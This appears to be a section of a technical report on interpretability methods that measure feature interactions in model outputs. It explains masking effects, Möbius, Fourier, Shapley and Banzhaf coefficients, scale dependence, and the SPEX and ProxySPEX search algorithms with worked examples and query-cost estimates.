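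In text, which way of hiding words gives the higher score can depend on length. *ICE* (2026) scores explanations by a win rate and compares deleting words with replacing them with retrieved text. For explanations of Llama 3.2 based on attention weights, the win rate on pairs of short sentences was 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with retrieved text. On long film reviews, the rates for Llama 3.2 were 71.3 percent with deletion and 91.8 percent with retrieved text. *ICE* attributes this reversal to the fact that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, while retrieved text keeps the length natural.

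All these comparisons used models whose internals the researchers could access. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) tested a closed model, GPT-5 mini, by having it answer survey questions as people described by lists of attributes. Deleting the three most influential attributes changed 52.9 percent of the answers, and marking them as "not recorded" changed 54.3 percent. Repeating an identical prompt changed about 29.5 percent, so noise accounted for much of the apparent effect. The two masks changed similar numbers of answers, though not necessarily the same ones. Forms often contain unrecorded entries, which may be why the placeholder caused little more disruption than deletion.

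Because no single mask is right for every input, researchers can repeat an analysis with a second mask. An interaction that appears under both deletion and neutral replacement is less likely to be an artifact than an interaction that appears under only one. The second run doubles the number of model queries.

### The Möbius coefficient: what two features add together

Suppose an image has two features, a dog and a ball, and f scores how strongly the model supports a caption that mentions both. The model gives these scores:

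| Features kept | f(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| dog | 1 |
| ball | 1 |
| dog and ball | 4 |

The dog alone adds 1 and the ball alone adds 1, so without an interaction the full image would score 2. It scores 4, and the remaining 2 is the interaction. The Möbius coefficient extends this subtraction to any set of features S:

I(S) = Σ over all subsets L of S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) f(L)

Here |S| is the number of features in S. The formula gives 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2 for the pair and 1 − 0 = 1 for the dog alone.

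Möbius coefficients are also called AND interactions, because each one counts only when all its features are present. The model's score is the sum of the coefficients of every subset of the kept features, including the empty set. The full image scores 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. An image with only the dog scores 0 + 1 = 1, because hiding the ball removes both the ball's coefficient and the pair's.

With more than two features, it matters what happens to the rest of the input. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, write the interaction of S against a background T, a set of other features that stay in the input:

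Δ_S f(T) = Σ over all subsets L of S of (−1)^(|S| − |L|) f(T ∪ L)

The Möbius coefficient is the case where T is empty, so everything else is hidden. In an image with 48 cells, the Möbius coefficient of a pair depends only on images with at least 46 cells masked, which are the least natural inputs in the experiment.

The Banzhaf interaction instead averages Δ_S f(T) over all possible backgrounds. Suppose the image also contains grass, and the four scores above are those with the grass hidden. If the scores with the grass visible are 1, 2, 2 and 3, the interaction there is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. The Möbius coefficient for the dog and the ball is still 2, but their Banzhaf interaction is (2 + 0) / 2 = 1. The values differ because the Möbius coefficient describes the pair on its own, while the Banzhaf interaction describes it in an average context.

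### The Fourier coefficient: even and odd

SPEX searches for interactions in a different form, the Fourier transform. With n features, the Fourier coefficient of a set T is

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ over all sets S of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) f(S)

where |S ∩ T| is the number of features in T that remain in the input. A score gets a plus sign if that number is even and a minus sign if it is odd, so the coefficient measures how f depends on parity. For the dog and the ball, F = (0 − 1 − 1 + 4) / 4 = 0.5.

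| Set | Möbius coefficient | Fourier coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.5 |
| dog | 1 | −1 |
| ball | 1 | −1 |
| dog and ball | 2 | 0.5 |

The coefficient of the empty set, 1.5, is the average score over all four masks. The dog's coefficient is negative even though the dog raises the score, because the sign convention subtracts the scores with the dog present. The average score is 0.5 without the dog and 2.5 with it, so the coefficient is (0.5 − 2.5)/2 = −1.

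To recover a score, the researcher adds up the Fourier coefficients, using the same signs. For the full image, this gives 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4. Unlike a Möbius coefficient, a Fourier coefficient contributes to the score for every mask, and only its sign changes.

The signs also depend on what S means. Kang and colleagues' paper first uses S for the features that the researcher masks, and shortly afterward for the ones that remain. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, defines S as the features kept, as do all the formulas above. Reading S as the hidden features would flip the sign of every Fourier coefficient for an odd number of features. The dog's coefficient would become +1, and the pair's would stay at 0.5.

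### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, and the Banzhaf value are both marginal attributions. Both average the change in f when feature i joins a group of other features, but they weight the groups differently:

Shapley value of i = Σ over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Banzhaf value of i = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ over all sets S without i of [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

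*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains the Shapley weights by adding the features one at a time in random order. The dog adds 1 if it comes first and 4 − 1 = 3 if it comes after the ball, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The ball's is also 2. The Banzhaf value weights every group of other features equally, which makes no difference with two features, so it is 2 as well.

Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ when there are three or more features. For example, if a question has three clues and the score is 1 with all three and 0 otherwise, each clue has a Shapley value of 1/3. Its Banzhaf value is 1/4, because adding it changes the score for only one of the four possible groups of other clues. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the scores for the full and empty inputs, which is 1 here, while the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4.

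In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) compute Shapley values another way, by dividing each Möbius coefficient equally among its features. The dog gets its own 1 plus half of the pair's 2, for a total of 2, which is also what it would get if it added 2 in every context.

Once a researcher has the Fourier coefficients, all the other quantities follow from them. Kang and colleagues derive these conversions:

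| Quantity | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient of S | (−2)^\|S\| × sum of F(T) over all T that contain S | Pair: 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Banzhaf interaction of S | (−2)^\|S\| × F(S) | Pair: 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Banzhaf value of i | −2 × F({i}) | Dog: −2 × (−1) = 2 |
| Shapley value of i | −2 × sum of F(T)/\|T\| over all T of odd size that contain i | Dog: −2 × (−1) = 2 |

Formulas copied from the summary tables in the SPEX and *ProxySPEX* papers can give wrong scores. The SPEX table omits the factor of −2 from the Shapley value, which would give the dog a score of −1. The *ProxySPEX* table has −2F(T) for Banzhaf interactions of every size, which would change the interaction between the dog and the ball from +2 to −1.

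### Synergy and redundancy

When features each support an answer, a positive interaction between them is a synergy, since they add more together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative interaction is a redundancy. Two patches of the same dog might each raise the score by 1 alone but by only 1.2 together, because one patch is nearly enough to recognize a dog. Their interaction is 1.2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.8. Butler and colleagues found redundancies of this kind among near-duplicate images in a classifier's training data.

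A negative interaction can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that the interaction's sign and size do not show which is happening. If either feature alone raises the score from 0 to 1 and both together also give 1, they are substitutes, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If the first feature alone gives 1, the second alone gives 0 and both together give 0, the second cancels the first, and the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. A reader also needs the individual scores to distinguish the two cases.

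The labels also assume that f measures support for the answer the features favor. Suppose two words each lower the score for the correct answer by 1 and together lower it by 4. Their interaction is −4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = −2, which would be labeled redundancy even though the words reinforce each other in favor of the wrong answer. If f measured support for the wrong answer instead, all the signs would reverse and the interaction would be +2.

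Any method that removes one feature at a time can underestimate the importance of features that substitute for each other, because the model can rely on one when the other is missing. When an experiment in *Answering the persona, not the person* withheld the most influential attribute from GPT-5 mini, the attribute that had ranked second became the best predictor of the model's answers on 13 of 15 questions.

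### Interactions that come from the mask

An unsuitable mask can change an interaction as well as individual scores. Suppose the model's score for the image with both the dog and the ball blurred is −3 instead of 0, while the other three scores stay the same. The Möbius coefficient becomes 4 − 1 − 1 − 3 = −1, so the apparent synergy turns into a redundancy even though the model's responses to the recognizable images have not changed.

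Side effects of masking cancel out of the interaction if each hidden feature lowers the score by the same amount, or if all four scores shift by a constant. Effects that grow faster or slower than the number of hidden features remain in the interaction. For example, a model may still recognize an image with a few blurred cells but fail to recognize anything once most of the image is blurred. A researcher who checks only whether masking lowers the score on average would not notice this.

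Ren and colleagues describe how masks can fail to fully remove existing interactions and can also create new ones. Suppose a model recognizes a bird's head from the combination of forehead, eyes and beak. If blurring the forehead only weakens this pattern, what remains of it will appear as an interaction between the eyes and the beak. If all three parts are masked in black, the masks may together form a black line that the model recognizes as something else.

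Their worked example is a model that computes (p − 2)(q − 3) from the inputs p = 3 and q = 4. The product is zero when p = 2 or q = 3, so these are the right values to represent absence. The table compares these values with a mask that sets both inputs to 1.

| | Absence values 2 and 3 | Absence values 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score with both inputs masked | 0 | 2 |
| Möbius coefficient of p | 0 | −4 |
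| Möbius coefficient of q | 0 | −3 |
| Möbius coefficient of the pair | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley value of p | 0.5 | −1 |
| Shapley value of q | 0.5 | 0 |

The model and input are the same in both columns. With the right values, the explanation is a single interaction of 1. The wrong values produce two large individual effects, make the interaction six times as large and make q seem irrelevant. Ren and colleagues prove that, for functions of this product form, m wrong values can split one interaction into as many as 2^m patterns.

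Masks were compared on real networks by how much of the original interactions remained after masking and how much new interaction the masking introduced. Lower values are better for both.

| Images | Zero | Average value | Blur | Conditional replacement | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

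Filling with the average value worked better than blurring for the digits but worse for the photographs, so neither is safe to recommend in general. The learned values come from Ren and colleagues' method, which selects fills that make the explanation as simple as possible. This makes sense if the model relies on few interactions, but it is a poor starting point for finding out how many it relies on. The method also requires a lot of computation.

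### Interactions depend on the scale

Even with a perfect mask, the same responses can show synergy, redundancy or no interaction, depending on the units of f. Suppose a model chooses between two captions, and f is the logit of the first minus the logit of the second. The probability of the first caption is then 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

| Features kept | Logit difference | Probability | Log-probability |
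|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0.018 | −4.018 |
| dog | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |
| ball | −1 | 0.269 | −1.313 |
| dog and ball | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **+0.36** | **−1.52** |

Each feature adds 3 logits whether or not the other is present, so the two do not interact on the logit scale. But probabilities change slowly near 0 and fastest around one half, so the first feature raises the probability by 0.25 and the second by 0.61, a synergy of 0.36. On the log-probability scale, the features look redundant because the first adds 2.70 and the second only 1.19, since log-probability cannot go above zero and levels off as the caption becomes likely.

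Interactions in general depend on the scale used to measure the output. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) gives separate definitions of "no interaction" for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds, which is the logit difference in the table. Scores for single features also depend on the scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) analyzes a model whose features add up on an underlying scale such as log-odds. On that scale, a feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature, but in probabilities it also depends on the other features.

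A claim that features interact is therefore incomplete without the scale. Differences in scale also limit comparisons between studies. Kang and colleagues used the difference between two log-probabilities in their language case, which is a log-odds scale for the two answers, and the log-probability of a complete response in their image case. An interaction of the same size does not mean the same thing in the two cases.

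The choice between probabilities and logit differences depends on the purpose, since neither is the model's "true" scale. Probabilities are better for estimating how often users will see a certain answer. Logit differences are better for testing whether two pieces of evidence add together in the model's final calculation, because they remove the nonlinearity that the conversion to probabilities introduces.

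Some interactions remain under any rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order. The interaction between the dog and the ball disappears if we take square roots, which turns the scores 0, 1, 1 and 4 into 0, 1, 1 and 2. The interaction between "never" and "fails" is positive on every such scale. In the invented scores for "Her acting never fails to impress", adding "never" lowers the score when "fails" is absent and raises it when "fails" is present, and a rescaling that preserves order cannot reverse either change. A reversal like this is much better evidence that a model combines two words than a positive interaction on one scale.

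### Why high-order interactions are hard to measure

A Möbius coefficient for k features adds and subtracts 2^k measured scores. If the scores have independent errors of the same typical size, the coefficient's standard error is √(2^k) times that of a single score. The table applies this to scores estimated by counting answers, with answer rates near 50 percent and a target standard error of 0.05.

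| Order k | Scores in the sum | Standard error, relative to one score | Responses needed per mask | Responses in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 800 | 6,400 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 102,400 | about 105 million |

These totals apply to a single interaction that the researcher has already chosen. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm, which searched for Möbius coefficients directly, failed in practice because of amplified noise.

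Fourier coefficients avoid much of this because each one averages over all the measured scores. Suppose an input has ten features and the only interaction is a Möbius coefficient of 2 among four of them. The researcher measures each of the 1,024 possible masks once, with an error of 0.5. Computing the Möbius coefficient directly uses only 16 of the scores and gives a standard error of 4 × 0.5 = 2, as large as the coefficient itself. The corresponding Fourier coefficient is only 2/16 = 0.125, but it is eight standard errors from zero because it uses all 1,024 scores, which reduces the standard error to 0.5/32, or about 0.016.

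The advantage comes from using more of the data, so part of it disappears when the researcher converts the Fourier coefficients back to Möbius coefficients. The conversion multiplies a fourth-order Fourier coefficient by 16, so an error of 0.05 becomes an error of 0.8 in the Möbius coefficient. Kang and colleagues limit this error by keeping only the few largest Fourier coefficients and setting the rest to zero, which removes their noise. This works well if most of the discarded coefficients are close to zero.

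With more than a few dozen features, there are too many masks to measure them all, and sampling them adds another error that also grows with the order. For a common way of estimating Shapley interactions of order k among n features, where k is at least two, Thies and colleagues prove an upper limit on the variance that is proportional to n^(k − 1) divided by the number of masks sampled. With 20 features and the same number of masks, going from pairs to triples raises this limit by a factor of 20, even if the model always returns the same score for the same input.

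## Finding the important interactions with few queries

An input with n features has 2ⁿ masks. For 64 features that is about 18 billion billion, too many to measure. Listing every interaction also becomes impractical, because the number of interactions up to order d grows roughly as n^d. Sixty-four features form 2,016 pairs, 41,664 triples and about 8.3 million groups of up to five. Several older methods estimate every interaction up to a chosen order. In their tests, Kang and colleagues could run fourth-order versions of these methods on inputs of up to 15 features and second-order versions on inputs of up to 63.

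SPEX and ProxySPEX avoid listing every possible interaction by assuming that most interactions are close to zero and that the rest follow a pattern. They fail when these assumptions are wrong.

### Why a search can work

Both algorithms assume that few interactions matter (sparsity) and that each of these involves only a few features (low order). ProxySPEX also assumes that if a group of features matters jointly, its smaller subgroups usually matter too (hierarchy).

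The evidence for sparsity comes mostly from Möbius coefficients. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) counted an interaction as salient if its effect exceeded 5 percent of the largest effect, and found only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in the networks it tested. Thousands of interactions below that cutoff could still add up to a large effect. *Can the Inference Logic of Large Language Models be Disentangled* (2023) used interactions to predict language models' outputs on masked sentences, and found that the error usually kept shrinking as more interactions were included.

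Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that a network has relatively few important Möbius coefficients if it has no interactions above some order, its average confidence rises as more of the input becomes visible, and its confidence does not collapse when parts are hidden. They also found that high-order interactions were close to zero in three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on a reading comprehension dataset. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) builds on these conditions.

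The conditions are plausible for recognizing a partly hidden dog but less so for reasoning problems. If an argument needs every premise, hiding one can remove all support for the conclusion. If a puzzle contains a misleading sentence, hiding it can make the model more confident in the right answer. The proof therefore gives little assurance for reasoning prompts, which matter most here.

Some of the reported sparsity also comes from how researchers extract interactions. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* divides the model's score into a part made of AND interactions and a part made of OR interactions, which count when at least one of their features is present. Many divisions are possible, and the method chooses one by minimizing the total size of all the interactions, which favors a short list.

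A function with few nonzero Möbius coefficients can still have many nonzero Fourier coefficients, and SPEX searches for the Fourier coefficients. A single AND interaction of k features spreads over 2^k Fourier coefficients of equal size. Four features give a manageable 16 coefficients, but ten give 1,024. Möbius sparsity therefore helps SPEX only when the interactions also involve few features. Kang and colleagues set SPEX up for interactions of up to about five features because most of the interactions they found had fewer than five.

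Butler and colleagues define the Direct Subset Rate to measure hierarchy. The researcher takes the feature sets with the k largest Fourier coefficients, removes one feature at a time from each set, and finds the share of the resulting smaller sets that are also among the k. The rate is the average of these shares. Suppose the four largest coefficients belong to the empty set, "never", "acting", and the pair "never" and "fails". The empty set counts as 1 by convention. Each single word also counts as 1, because removing it leaves the empty set, which is on the list. The pair counts as 0.5, because "never" is on the list and "fails" is not. The rate is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 87.5 percent.

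Butler and colleagues found Direct Subset Rates above 80 percent on a film-review task and an image-captioning task. Both tests used small encoder models, and the coefficients came from SPEX, which could have missed high-order interactions that have no important subgroups. The high rates support using ProxySPEX as a search method, but they don't show that models build large combinations out of smaller ones. If a model responds only when four clues are all present, no smaller group of clues has any effect when the rest are hidden, yet all 16 Fourier coefficients are equally large and the Direct Subset Rate is 100 percent.

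### SPEX: mixing the coefficients and separating them again

SPEX chooses all its masks in advance. It gives every feature a random string of eight bits and creates one mask for each of the 256 possible strings. A mask keeps a feature if the number of positions where the mask's string and the feature's string both have a 1 is odd.

The researcher sends the 256 masked inputs to the model and computes the Fourier transform of the scores. This yields 256 numbers, each the sum of many of the full function's 2ⁿ Fourier coefficients. Adding the strings of an interaction's features bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives a string that determines which sum includes the interaction's coefficient. In effect, SPEX sorts all the interactions at random into 256 bins.

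The mixing is useful because most coefficients are close to zero. In reviews of 64 to 127 words, SPEX found 118 nonzero coefficients on average. If 118 large coefficients fall into 256 bins at random, each has a 63 percent chance of being the only large one in its bin. SPEX repeats the procedure with three independent sets of strings, which raises each coefficient's chance of being the only large one in its bin at least once to 95 percent.

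A bin's value doesn't show which interaction it contains, so SPEX repeats the 256 masks but switches a fixed list of features, hiding those a mask had kept and keeping those it had hidden. An interaction's coefficient changes sign if the list contains an odd number of its features and otherwise stays the same. SPEX does this with several lists and identifies the interaction from the pattern of sign changes.

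For the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", one bin might contain a coefficient of 1.75 for "never" and "fails" together and another of −0.20 for "impress", but the researcher would see only the bin's total.

| Words switched | "never" and "fails" | "impress" | Total in the bin | Has the total changed sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | +1.75 | −0.20 | +1.55 | |
| Her, impress | +1.75 | +0.20 | +1.95 | no |
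| acting, impress | +1.75 | +0.20 | +1.95 | no |
| never, impress | −1.75 | +0.20 | −1.55 | yes |
| fails, impress | −1.75 | +0.20 | −1.55 | yes |
| to, impress | +1.75 | +0.20 | +1.95 | no |

With these lists, each word and each pair of words has a different signature. "Never" alone would change the sign only in the third list, and "impress" alone would change it in all five. Only "never" and "fails" together produce the signature no, no, yes, yes, no.

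SPEX then estimates the coefficient by averaging the five switched totals, with the signs of the third and fourth reversed. This gives 1.79, close to the true 1.75. Subtracting the estimate, with the appropriate sign, from all six totals leaves −0.24 for the unswitched masks and between +0.16 and +0.24 for the other five. Every list now changes the sign, which is the pattern for "impress".

Five lists are not enough for larger groups, because "Her acting never" and "fails to impress" would have the same signature. One wrong sign could also point to the wrong words. SPEX therefore takes its lists from a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code used to recover messages sent over noisy connections. Here the message is the interaction, and the noise comes from the small coefficients in the same bin and random variation in the model's responses. For 64 features the code needs 35 lists, so SPEX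 sends 3 sets × 256 masks × 36 versions = 27,648 queries.

Kang and colleagues prove that the decoding works if the number of wrong signs plus the number of features in the interaction is at most five. Decoding is therefore guaranteed for a pair with up to three wrong signs and for a group of five with none, but there is no guarantee for a group of six. A refinement called soft decoding often does better by retrying with the least certain signs reversed. SPEX accepts an interaction only if its string matches the bin and the totals closely follow its signature.

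Each interaction also falls into a bin in each of the other two sets, so SPEX subtracts the estimated coefficient there too. This can leave another large coefficient alone in a bin where two used to overlap. SPEX then decodes and subtracts that coefficient, and repeats the process until it finds no new ones. Kang and colleagues call this step message passing because information about each interaction moves back and forth between the bins and the list of coefficients found so far.

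The result is a surrogate that predicts the model's score for any mask:

predicted f(S) = Σ over the interactions T that SPEX found of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) × estimated F(T)

Since no mask depends on an earlier response, the researcher can send all the queries at once. Kang and colleagues left the theoretical analysis of SPEX for later work, and the older algorithm they adapted failed on every problem they tried. The case for SPEX therefore depends on its experimental results.

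### How well the surrogates fit

Kang and colleagues tested each surrogate on 10,000 new random masks per input and measured the surrogate fit (R²), the share of the variation in the model's output that the surrogate predicted. They used DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, for the film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight language model, for the other two tasks. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting, adding or sorting based on a paragraph. The last column gives the best result from the methods that list every interaction, where these were feasible.

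| Input | SPEX | LIME | Best method that lists interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | not feasible |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | not feasible |
| DROP, 64–127 words | 0.51 | 0.30 | not feasible |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | not feasible |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
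| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | not feasible |

SPEX beats LIME throughout, which is good evidence that the models' responses are not just sums of separate effects. Its main advantage over methods that list interactions is that it still runs on long inputs. On HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences, a method that considers only single sentences and pairs did slightly better than SPEX. Kang and colleagues suggest that listing all the low-order Fourier coefficients and fitting them directly may work better for short inputs.

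SHAP did far worse than LIME on this measure, with an R² of −1.17 on the reviews of 64 to 127 words. A negative R² means that the surrogate predicts worse than always guessing the average score. This is weak evidence about SHAP's usefulness, since Shapley values are designed to divide up the score of the full input, not to predict scores for random masks.

An R² of 0.87 leaves 13 percent of the variation unexplained, so the typical error is 36 percent of the scores' standard deviation (the square root of 0.13). For HotpotQA, where the R² is 0.63, the typical error is 61 percent. Kang and colleagues computed these scores from logits and logprobs, so random sampling of answers doesn't contribute to the error. The unexplained variation could come from many weak interactions, a few high-order ones, or errors in the coefficients that SPEX did find, and the R² doesn't show which. An interaction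 missing from the surrogate may therefore still be present in the model.

The number of coefficients that SPEX finds is also ambiguous evidence of sparsity, although Kang and colleagues cite such figures to support it. The number falls from 370 in the shortest reviews to 82 in the longest, but the fit also falls, from 1.00 to 0.71. The number more likely falls because SPEX misses more interactions in long reviews than because the classifier uses fewer.

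Random masks are also very different from the input the researcher wants to explain. With 64 features, a random mask keeps 32 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so the full prompt is eight standard deviations from the average test case. A surrogate can fit the random masks well and still mispredict the effect of removing one or two words from the full prompt. LIME gives more weight to masks close to the original, so it is at some disadvantage in this test.

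Kang and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a removal test. They used each surrogate to choose the features whose removal should change the output most, then removed them and measured the change. On inputs too long for the methods that list interactions, removing the features SPEX chose changed the output more than removing those chosen by the marginal methods.

### ProxySPEX: decision trees and a tenfold saving

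ProxySPEX replaces the coding theory with standard machine learning. The researcher draws random masks that keep each feature with a probability of one half, sends them to the model, and records the scores, then fits gradient-boosted trees to the results. A decision tree predicts a score through a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the mask keeps a certain feature. Boosting adds up hundreds or thousands of small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones.

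Trees are good at finding hierarchical interactions because the fitting procedure first splits on the feature that reduces the error most, then finds the next most useful feature within each branch. If "never" has some effect by itself, the tree splits on it early, and splitting on "fails" within each branch can then show that "fails" has opposite effects in the two branches.

Next, ProxySPEX extracts the Fourier coefficients from the fitted trees using simple arithmetic and no further queries. For example, a tree might reproduce the invented sentiment scores for this sentence: +3 with "never" and "fails", −2 with only "fails", −1 with only "never", and +1 with neither. At each question in the tree, half the sum of the two branches gives the coefficients for feature sets that exclude that feature, and half the difference (hidden minus kept) gives the coefficients for sets that include it.

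| Part of the tree | Coefficient without "fails" | Coefficient with "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| "never" hidden | (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5 | (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 |
| "never" kept | (−1 + 3)/2 = 1 | (−1 − 3)/2 = −2 |

Combining the two rows in the same way gives (−0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.25 for the empty set, (−0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.75 for "never", (1.5 − 2)/2 = −0.25 for "fails" and (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75 for the pair. For a collection of trees, each coefficient is the sum of the corresponding coefficients of the individual trees.

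ProxySPEX keeps only the largest coefficients. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 were enough to match the fit of the full set on film reviews and image captions. As a last step, the researcher can re-estimate the selected coefficients directly from the model's scores. ProxySPEX uses the new values only if they predict better in cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the surrogate on part of the data and tests it on the rest.

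ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX to reach the same fit on the reviews and captions. Across four tasks, its fit was about 15 to 25 percent better than LASSO's, a linear regression that sets the coefficients of unimportant features to zero. ProxySPEX also kept improving with more masks after LASSO had stopped. At these smaller query budgets, SPEX was competitive with LASSO only when the number of masks was large.

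The saving in time was smaller, about threefold with DistilBERT and fivefold with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Those models respond so quickly that fitting the trees takes a noticeable share of the total time. Queries to a closed model are slow and cost money, so the tenfold reduction in queries matters more there. Butler and colleagues have added both algorithms to SHAP-IQ, an open-source library.

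### What newer tree methods add

Thies and colleagues start from the same random masks and boosted trees but skip the Fourier coefficients. Their method, ProxySHAP, calculates interactions directly from the leaves of each tree. A leaf with the prediction c contributes to the Banzhaf interaction of S only if all the features in S appear on the path to that leaf. Its contribution is

(−1)^u × c / 2^(p − |S|)

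where p is the number of features on the path and u is the number of features in S that the path requires to be hidden. In the tree for "never" and "fails", the four leaves contribute 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, which is the same result as 4 × 1.75 from the Fourier coefficient.

The direct calculation matters for deep trees, because a tree of depth d can have up to 4^d Fourier coefficients. The standard version of ProxySPEX keeps just enough of them to cover 95 percent of their total squared size, which loses some accuracy. In most of the tests by Thies and colleagues, the direct calculation was between 2 and more than 10,000 times as fast. This speedup applies only to the work done after the model has answered, so it doesn't reduce the number of queries.

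ProxySHAP can also correct for the trees' mistakes by subtracting their predictions from the model's scores and estimating interactions in what is left. This would remove the error completely if the researcher could measure every mask. With fewer masks, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than n^(k − 1) for interactions of order k. With 64 features, that threshold is 64 for pairs but 4,096 for triples. Even for pairs, they saw a benefit on medium-sized inputs only with more than 10,000 masks.

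ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX on most of the 54 datasets in a benchmark, often by a wide margin. However, 46 of the datasets are tabular, and only one involves language, using a review classifier with 14 features. Thies and colleagues also gave both methods the same trees with default settings, whereas the usual version of ProxySPEX first tunes its trees. The comparison shows that direct extraction loses less information, but it doesn't show how the two methods would compare on a long prompt to a current chat model.

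A separate test on CLIP, which is closer to this report's subject, used 200 image-caption pairs with about 60 to 72 features each and between 1,000 and 100,000 queries. ProxySHAP without the correction chose important features better than ProxySPEX and took about a tenth of the computing time. Adding the correction brought no improvement.

The number and depth of the trees also affect the result. With few queries or many features, 2,000 shallow trees worked better than the default of 100 deeper ones. A researcher can test different settings on the same responses without querying the model again.

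### A budget for 64 features

At its benchmark setting, SPEX needs 27,648 queries for a 64-word prompt, which is slightly longer than the altered trolley problem that Kang and colleagues gave to GPT-4o mini. Using 64 or 16 masks per set instead of 256 reduces this to 6,912 or 1,728 queries, but leaves fewer bins for separating the interactions.

Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with between 2n log₂(n) and 8n log₂(n) masks, where n is the number of features, a rule of thumb from the theory of sparse signal recovery. For 64 features, the largest budget is 8 × 64 × log₂(64) = 3,072 queries. This is one ninth of the SPEX budget, but it doesn't guarantee the same fit on a particular prompt.

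Without logprobs, each mask needs repeated responses. At 1.6 cents per query, the earlier estimate for Claude Fable 5.2, the costs are:

| Responses per mask | SPEX: queries | SPEX: cost | ProxySPEX: queries | ProxySPEX: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27,648 | $442 | 3,072 | $49 |
| 10 | 276,480 | $4,424 | 30,720 | $492 |
| 100 | 2,764,800 | $44,237 | 307,200 | $4,915 |

These are costs for explaining one answer to one prompt.

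SPEX can work with few responses per mask if the interactions are strong, because each bin averages 256 scores. A single yes-or-no response has a standard error of up to 0.5, and averaging reduces this to about 0.03. A coefficient of 0.10 would then almost always show the right sign. A coefficient of 0.02 would show the wrong sign in roughly nine of the 35 lists, which is too many for the code to correct. Ten responses per mask would reduce the wrong signs for the weaker coefficient to about one, and SPEX could usually identify a pair.

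With ProxySPEX, querying a new mask is usually a better use of money than repeating an old one, because a new mask also adds information about a different combination. Repetition is more useful for the masks that test the surrogate, because noise in their scores makes the fit look worse. Butler and colleagues used 1,000 test masks per input, which would add about a third to the 3,072 queries. Cross-validation avoids these extra queries but gives a rougher estimate of the fit.

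### When the interactions are dense or of high order

SPEX depends on finding large coefficients that are alone in their bins. With 118 large coefficients, 95 percent are alone in at least one of the three sets. With 1,000, only about 6 percent are, and with 2,000, almost none are. SPEX then cannot start decoding, and subtraction does not help because it requires at least one correctly decoded coefficient. Using more masks per set would create more bins but require proportionally more queries.

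ProxySPEX fails in a different way. Suppose a score is high when two words are both present or both absent and low when only one is present. Hiding either word alone makes no difference on average, so splitting on either one first doesn't improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues tested a more extreme case, an artificial function with ten interactions of five features each and no effects from smaller groups. Boosted trees did poorly on it, and Butler and colleagues warn that interactions from a poorly fitting proxy may not represent the model's reasoning. SPEX doesn't need large interactions to be accompanied by effects from smaller groups, so it is the safer choice when a researcher suspects this kind of structure and can make enough queries.

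High-order interactions are a problem for both algorithms, because random masks rarely keep all the features involved. For example, a model might be able to answer a question only if ten particular sentences are all visible. About one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten, so a study with 3,072 masks would include about three that do. The trees would probably treat those three as noise. SPEX would represent the interaction as 1,024 tiny coefficients, many of which would involve too many features to decode.

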